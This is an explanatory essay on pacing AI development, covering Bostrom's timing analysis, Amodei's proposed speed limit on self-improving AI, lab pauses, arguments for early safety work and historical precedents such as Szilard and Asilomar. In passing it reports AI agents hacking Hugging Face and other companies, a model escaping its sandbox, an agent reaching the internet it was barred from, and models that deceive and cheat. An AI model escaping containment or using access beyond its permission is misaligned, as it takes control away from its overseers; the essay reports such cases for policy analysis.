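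These calculations leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom says in an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse the timing that best protects humanity's whole future, but set this aside for length. When a person dies of old age, others can carry on, but extinction would also prevent all future generations. Someone who gives much weight to future people should therefore use something closer to the lower background risk, and wait longer. People alive today may also want to wait longer. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that concern for children favours a later date while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one.

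The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was less willing to treat the calculation as one consideration among several. In *Full speed ahead*, he called the position accelerationist and abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper favours speed under many of its assumptions, but Bostrom says that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AI with roughly the full range of human abilities and then pause briefly before using it widely. Once researchers have the actual system, they can learn more by testing it under controlled conditions, and can use it to help with safety research. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for perhaps another year, before the easier problems run out. He also suggests basing the launch date on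 test results instead of fixing it in advance, so that a system that repeatedly failed its safety tests would be launched later than one that passed.

Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, before people had a chance to get used to weaker systems. A pause meant to be short could become permanent, as each new group of decision-makers found reasons to put off the launch.

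He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement system, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought any lead a company had was only a few months.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, staff at leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argued for laying this groundwork in advance, because companies and governments that waited until they needed it might be unable to coordinate at all.

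In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not want them to stop training. His reasons were that AI's growing part in building new AI had made progress much faster since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

Amodei also addressed what people would do with the extra time, which the case for delay depends on. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now learn from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's, in that time becomes more valuable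 once there is a relevant system to study. They differ about when that point comes, since Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough to learn from.

OpenAI has paused training more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. In late September, OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models because an agent that should have had no internet access had reached an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company set AI agents to attack its own training environments. Almost every service still connected to the outside in some way had a vulnerability that gave the agents limited internet access.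 OpenAI resumed training in October with that access cut off.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. These pauses are evidence that a company can stop for weeks during a race and find faults worth fixing. They are weaker evidence about alignment, since patching a computer network keeps a model contained without changing what it tries to do.

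### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader limits on the pace of frontier development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

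Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

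A fixed wait has the greatest effect when generations of AI get shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is six generations away, the next generation takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table adds a wait before each generation, and no progress happens during the wait.

| Wait before each generation | Time for all six |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
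| 14 days | 15 months |
| 60 days | 24 months |
| 90 days | 30 months |

Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into twelve months, just as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Chalmers's example. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation rules this out and adds 12 to 18 months over six generations, roughly the year or two that Amodei wanted. A 14-day wait adds less than three months. The actual delays would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

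The waiting period is also a small example of differential technological development. Anthropic's version stops a new model from helping to make future models more capable, but lets it work on safety immediately. This requires someone to tell the two kinds of research apart, but a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want shared, adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that society could raise these limits as it gained more trust in safety techniques. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

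Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A waiting period is easier to define because it needs only a date and a rule about which models count.

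Neither plan would work for long if only one country followed it. In September Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown and, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments have since moved a little closer, and in his second essay Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

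### Regulatory capture, or too little

Some critics think these plans would mainly help the companies that propose them, through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The conservative commentary site Hot Air argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who fears that the big laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

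Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a more moderate objection in September. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that an uncontrolled commercial race is dangerous, but does not think the company winning it should decide its pace, even if the company's chief executive is sincere.

The charge fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, because the company with the best new model loses most by not using it. But a company could still gain from a weak limit that satisfied the public and prevented stricter laws.

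Other critics say the limits are too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises an earlier comparison of the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei proposed slowing to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop the car. Casar likewise responded to Amodei by calling again for the ban that Casar and Sanders had proposed.

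It is also hard to check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough and what counts as safety research. The post still accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Independent evaluators inside the company could check much of this if they had enough access. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

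TheZvi's larger complaint is about Amodei's rejection of a full pause. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. TheZvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, his main objection is that rivals would not stop. Otherwise, the case for waiting only 60 to 90 days depends on his confidence that developers can make the risk small in the time available, and TheZvi finds no argument for that confidence in the essay.

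## The argument for attention before the event

People can start studying a singularity long before anyone has to decide whether to slow down. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people, say, should be thinking hard about it now. Their thinking might not improve the outcome much, but nobody can judge whether it will without first doing a good deal of it.

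Chalmers asked only that a hundred people, about one in 80 million of the world's population, think about the singularity. His argument doesn't support banning AI, racing to build it or building it in any particular way, because it gives no reason to believe that any of these would help.

Taken alone, his point about judgement would justify studying almost anything. For example, nobody can tell whether thinking about an invasion from another galaxy is useful without doing some of that thinking. A singularity deserves the effort only if it is reasonably likely and matters enormously. The first look at a question can also take little effort, since one person can spend a month on it and others can join if the first finds something worth pursuing.

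The point about judgement also weakens as researchers do the work. They have already modelled AI races and run experiments on how training shapes a system's values. Anyone who wants more people to do this work should be able to say what it has found so far.

### What a small chance is worth

The usual way to weigh an unlikely event is by expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a singularity has a 1% chance of happening and that, if it happens, early work will have raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. The chance that the work makes the difference is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If a good outcome means that all eight billion people survive and a bad one means that they all die, the work saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

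That figure is an average. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the work would make no difference, and in the remaining case it would save everyone.

A hundred people doing the work for ten years at $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million, or $2,500 per life if the work saved 80,000 lives in expectation. If it improved the odds by only a thousandth as much, it would save 80 lives in expectation, at $2.5 million each. Nobody has measured how much such work improves the odds, so the calculation does not show that it is worth the money.

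The work could also do harm. For example, a government that hears warnings about superintelligence might decide to build it before its rivals do. If the work is as likely to lower the odds of a good outcome by 0.1 points as to raise them by the same amount, the expected gain is zero, however many lives are at stake. Counting future generations would not change this, because it would increase the harm and the benefit equally.

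Inquiry can be valuable even when acting without it is as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a plan is equally likely to save an expected 80,000 lives or to cause an expected 80,000 deaths, and a study has a 75% chance of correctly identifying which. People who go ahead only if the study is favourable will do so half the time, and they will be right in three-quarters of those cases. Their average gain is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 80,000, or 20,000 lives, compared with zero if they go ahead without the study.

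Studying a singularity before it happens is useful because people can still drop a bad plan. This benefit disappears if the study cannot change anyone's mind, for instance because a company has already committed to its plan. It also shrinks if the study does harm, perhaps by teaching developers how to build more dangerous systems.

### Early work and late work

In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do work that reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict its form, its likelihood or the best way to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that regulation mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible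 that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work benefits from an early start. A group heading in the wrong direction does better to find out sooner, and people can use training for longer if they get it at the start of their careers. Recruiting people to a cause can matter even more. Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its original values. Money and political influence also require less foresight than specific research does, because people can redirect them to whatever problem turns out to matter.

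Some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people later cannot fully make up for a late start on it. Ord was least certain of this reason because the examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord therefore recommended a decade of work weighted towards setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with more research on specific dangers to follow. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or would attract mainstream academics. MacAskill took part in the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. In 2025 he told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had since seen how much early foundational work on misaligned AI mattered. He is not a detached observer, but the example fits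 Ord's exception.

Waiting for better information is useful only while people can still act on it. Wood's notes, *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), describe two ways people could lose that ability. They would lose economic power once AI could do almost every job better than they could, leaving them dependent on its owners. They would lose decision-making power once superintelligent systems made all the important choices. Wood thinks both problems are far easier to solve long beforehand, because "once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone".

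Leverage would plausibly fall sharply. Workers whose labour nobody needs cannot threaten to strike, and voters cannot easily overrule a system that controls the police. But leverage might fall gradually, and people might keep some of it if they had designed the system to accept correction. Even if Wood is right, the earliest work is not necessarily the best, because people know least then. The table combines the two effects for specific research, again with invented numbers.

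| When people do the research | Leverage they have | Chance they pick the right problem | Value (leverage × chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years before | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years before | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 years before | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Afterwards | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In this example, the research is most valuable about ten years before the event, but people can't time it that way without knowing the date. Ord credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to start sooner than the most likely date would suggest. If the event comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra contribution will count for more.

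Suppose that the value of an extra year of research is inversely proportional to the amount already done, and that researchers will have done 1,000 person-years of work if the event comes soon and 10,000 if it comes late. An extra year is then worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 10% chance, work aimed at it is worth slightly more than work aimed at the late case (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

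### Whether other problems matter more

Two of the commentators Chalmers was answering thought that talk of a singularity distracted people from worse dangers. By Chalmers's account, Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. A hundred people could study the singularity and still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

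Chalmers's reply works because he asks for only a hundred people. The first few people to study a neglected problem also tend to achieve more than the millionth person to join a crowded one. But that becomes a reason not to add more people once a field is crowded. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, that hundreds of people now work on AI governance alone. Chalmers's target has been met, so someone choosing between this field and preventing nuclear war has to ask what one more person would add to each.

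Dennett developed his objection in a short essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He feared that people would take steps that each made sense but together handed control to machines that did not understand what they were doing. For example, a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit, so doctors will defer to the program. People who depend on such machines may lose the skills to manage without them. Dennett also thought that an internet crash could destroy society within days, and that people should start working immediately to prevent one.

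Dennett called these machines "clueless". The word no longer suits systems that prove famous theorems, but people can still trust such systems with tasks they do badly. His worry also overlaps with worries about a singularity more than he allowed. *The Silent Consensus* describes a firm that gradually hands its decisions to AI and loses control in the way Dennett described, although its machines are highly competent. Keeping people able to check and overrule AI would help in both cases, so someone who shares Dennett's priorities need not see that work as a distraction.

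The objection applies better to people who think about little besides the singularity. Wood complains in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* that the subject gets far less attention than it deserves, but he also lists "singularity preoccupation" among the confusions about it. Since he wrote the book, the singularity has become front-page news. News coverage differs from the hard thinking that Chalmers wanted, and it takes up much more public attention than a hundred researchers do.

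### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Multiplying small chances by huge stakes can lead to absurd decisions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each for a ticket that is good for ten times as many years as the last but is 0.1% less likely to work. Every trade looks worthwhile. Yet after 693 trades the ticket is more likely to fail than to work, and after 50,000 its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

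Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles with tiny chances of enormous prizes must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Under a timid theory, a tiny extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however large the prize. Under a non-transitive theory, A can rank above B and B above C without A ranking above C. Ordinary expected value theory is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

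The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results and manage without it, as they have for most of history. On this view, a large product of stakes and probability does not oblige anyone to act, but people may still have ordinary reasons for caution.

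The case for studying a singularity does not depend on probabilities as small as those in a "Pascal's mugging", a demand that someone act on a tiny chance of a vast reward. According to *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has somewhere between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point about voting and work in most safety fields. In an invented example with a hundred researchers, each has about a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference, which is at the bottom of the range for campaign volunteers.

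The comparison is imperfect because the estimate for campaigners uses real vote totals, while the 0.1 percentage points are made up. This lack of evidence is a more serious problem than the chance being small, because someone who cannot defend a probability can always compensate by assuming larger stakes. If the future might contain ten million billion people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, and no available evidence could show whether the true chance was one in a trillion or a thousand times smaller.

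A high probability of a singularity would not solve this problem, because the argument depends on the chance that the work changes the outcome.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds a further difficulty for people who appeal to the distant future. High estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive another four centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher risk does not make removing this century's risk more valuable.

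Thorstad's point does not affect a calculation that counts only people now alive. It also loses its force if a well-handled singularity would make every later century much safer, but anyone who relies on that extra assumption needs to defend it.

### Treating an "if" as a "when"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises ethicists who write about technologies that may never exist. He describes how a sentence can begin with a remote possibility and end with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the possibility were certain. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality was murder. Some enthusiasts go from there to claiming that anyone who doubts present research is complicit in murder. Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce and that speculation diverts it from technologies already changing the world.

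He also gives an example of debate making a prediction look more credible than it is. *The Guardian* had described a future, thirty years away, in which brain implants are routine and life expectancy is 110. It called this anything but far-fetched and pointed to the fierce debate about it, but had not consulted the brain scientists or medical researchers who could have judged it. A hundred people studying the singularity could have the same effect if the public took the field's existence as evidence that the event was coming.

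Chalmers's argument remains clearly conditional because his calculation includes the 1% chance of a singularity. The condition is easier to miss in other claims. For example, Wood's remark about leverage is about what would follow if a singularity arrived, but a reader could mistake it for a forecast that one will.

Nordmann proposes studying the present conditions that decide whether the "if" can come true. When people say that the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues, he thinks the useful questions are whether the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it. Much research on AI now takes this approach. In its assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR examined whether AI was already speeding up the development of better AI.

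Two of Nordmann's own examples illustrate the harm in avoiding speculation. They were claims that people should prepare for molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, and that machines with greater agency would require changes to criminal law. Nearly twenty years later, molecular manufacturing still does not exist, but AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, and somebody has to decide who is responsible. A rule against speculation in 2007 would have discouraged useful legal work along with premature plans for molecular factories. Likelihood alone is also a poor guide, since people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down.

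### Leaving the work to later AI

Perhaps people should leave most of the work to machines that can do it better. The argument is that alignment is the only thing to work on beforehand, because a superintelligence with bad aims will take over and make any other preparation irrelevant, and one with good aims can solve the remaining problems itself.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting on some tasks. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a manual search for new drugs today has limited value. If automated researchers will soon work fifty times as fast as people, a year of human work now would save them about a week. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think waiting would be a mistake for many other tasks.

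| Task | Can it wait for later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | Mostly | Later AI will do it much faster |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should build expertise now |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | People could use weaker AI to take over first |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
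| Negotiating treaties and training officials | No | Both can take years, even with AI to help |
| Agreeing to share power after a race | No | The winner would have no reason to agree afterwards |

The last significant agreement on the use of space set a precedent that has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by about 2027. If their rules last as long, they could govern how people or machines divide up the resources of the solar system.

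Delays in human institutions would matter more during an intelligence explosion, because people would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They compare this to living through the last hundred years of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

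Rivals also have a reason to make a deal before they know who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Such a country would sign an agreement to share beforehand, but would have nothing to gain by signing once it had won. The agreement would be hard to enforce because it must bind a winner strong enough to ignore it, so the rivals would also have to build the means of enforcement in advance.

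Early work can also help people get useful help from AI sooner. Researchers can collect data that would let developers train useful abilities earlier, and governments can remove purchasing rules that would keep officials from using a good system in a crisis. Developers are already deciding whether their systems should flatter users or challenge them, and those choices may carry over to later AI advisers. If only a few leaders have access to the best AI advice, everyone else will find it harder to hold them to account.

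In a comment on a forum page about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader objects that the paper assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. If they can't, there will be no trustworthy superintelligence to leave problems to, and the most urgent early task will be deciding whether to build one. People also cannot leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because they would have to solve alignment to build it. Weaker systems may help with the research, as Bostrom expects, but people would first have to find out whether they could trust that help.

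### What "early" means in 2026

Chalmers was thinking in terms of a century, and Ord, in 2014, in terms of 25 to 35 years. Forecasts have since become much shorter. Ord cites a chart of predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the expected wait for AI with roughly human-level general intelligence fell from about fifty years to about five within five years. He also quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who said that a "long" forecast used to mean more than thirty years and now often means ten or twenty.

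A singularity is therefore now more likely than the 1% in Chalmers's example. If its probability is 50%, the same invented improvement of 0.1 percentage points in the odds is worth an expected four million lives. The size of that improvement is as uncertain as before, so the main dispute is now whether the work helps.

Shorter forecasts are still very uncertain. In March 2026, Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to 100 years away. Ord read a forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, as giving a 28% chance of such AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. These estimates came before AI's mathematical successes in the autumn and before the forecasts of superintelligence as soon as 2027 that Croxton reported.

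Ord compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the event is imminent, when only hasty responses will be possible. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

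The most useful kinds of work also change as the date gets closer. People can see the dangers more clearly, so research on specific problems is less likely to be misdirected. Recruitment has less time to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, at 10% to 25% a year. The table applies these rates to a field that starts with 100 people.

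| Time left | At 10% a year | At 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 121 people | 156 people |
| 10 years | 259 people | 931 people |
| 20 years | 673 people | 8,674 people |

If the event is two years away, a field has to rely mostly on the people it already has. Forethought considers ready-to-use plans for reducing risk most valuable in that case, while work with students or junior politicians is more useful if the event is ten or twenty years away. Based on rough estimates, Forethought favours preparing for an event two to ten years away to prevent an AI takeover, with researchers concentrating on the shorter end and funders on the longer end, and more than ten years away to make the future better if no takeover happens. Some of that long-term work still has to start now, because postponing it sometimes means losing something.

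In the July interview, Ord told Wiblin that governments still give too little weight to the chance that transformative AI will arrive soon. People who already work on the problem may give it too much, and he rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results quickly. A doctorate begun in 2026 would finish too late if superintelligence arrived in 2028, but with time to spare if it arrived in 2038.

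## What earlier warnings about dangerous technologies achieved

Past warnings about dangerous technologies offer a rough test of the argument for early work, because people sometimes acted on them. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published case studies of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering to find out whether anyone had ever prepared successfully for a danger as novel and distant as it believed the danger from AI to be. Neither study describes a simple success, which makes them more credible, because MIRI had an interest in a hopeful answer.

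### Szilard and the chain reaction

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. He filed a patent in 1934, four years before anyone discovered fission (the splitting of the uranium nucleus) and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret and proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

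Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep further results quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

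Fermi eventually dropped his opposition to secrecy, and an American journal agreed to hold back the New York group's papers. Prominent British physicists promised support. Szilard still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. He had written to Joliot in February that a cable would follow if anyone agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without one, the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. By the time the request came on 31 March, they had seen a news story wrongly suggesting that Americans had already announced the same result. They also feared losing credit and funding, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that a pact would work only if every laboratory able to do the research joined.

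Most of the relevant laboratories supported a pact to withhold fission results, but it failed because the French laboratory stayed out. In April 1939 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that suggested a route to plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June two other physicists published a description of the first step towards plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Protests over this helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which journals sent papers on fission. Within weeks the committee had stopped all sensitive publication in the United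 States, without government involvement.

It is hard to say what this secrecy achieved. Weart argues that withholding one result might have changed the course of the war. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons down in a reactor. German physicists, who did not have Fermi's result, concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that even the best German graphite was too impure. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 in the graphite Fermi eventually used. The Americans had found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel. By 1942 the German army knew that boron was contaminating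 its graphite but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. With Fermi's result, the Germans would have known that pure graphite worked, but they would still have needed a way to get it.

MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard also responded to the danger by helping to build the bomb. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might make one. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* gives the usual account that their letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. MIRI agrees that the letter led to a government committee on uranium, but finds no sign that the committee caused the programme's later acceleration. Szilard's technical work may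 have mattered more. The Nuclear Museum credits him with helping to obtain suitable graphite, helping to identify boron as a key impurity, and contributing ideas behind the reactor that first sustained a chain reaction, in December 1942. By then the German army had handed its own project to a civilian ministry because it expected that the project would not decide the war. In 1945 Szilard opposed using the bomb on Japan and warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union.

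His forecasts were remarkably good, but he was wrong about how close Germany was to building a bomb. Nobody knows whether the United States would have had one by 1945 without him. British physicists had independently worked out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, so his absence might have made little difference.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. This warning came three years before the first test, and the people who raised the question could also answer it.

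A nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if very hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. A Los Alamos report of August 1946 found that the losses were greater at every temperature, even under assumptions that exaggerated the rate of fusion, so the reaction would die out. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and another effect would then increase the losses.

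The report came out a year after the first test, but physicists had reached the same conclusion before the test, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Fermi was joking when he took bets at the test site on whether the explosion would wipe out life on Earth.

This is the clearest example of a worthwhile early check. A few physicists did it quickly, using physics they mostly understood, and the project could have stopped if the answer had been bad. However, the 1946 report recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Excellent physicists can also miscalculate. In 1954 Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released fifteen million because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

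The chance of such a mistake limits how reassuring any calculation can be. Suppose that one argument of this kind in 1,000 contains a serious error, and that if this one did, the test would have had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere. The risk of ignition would then have been 1 in 100,000. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would have been about 23,000.

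### Asilomar

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They had planned to put this recombinant DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, a new method made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and laboratories everywhere complied.

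In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. They had little data. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, interjected that nobody could even measure the risks. The meeting recommended going ahead with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. These included better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the rules a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

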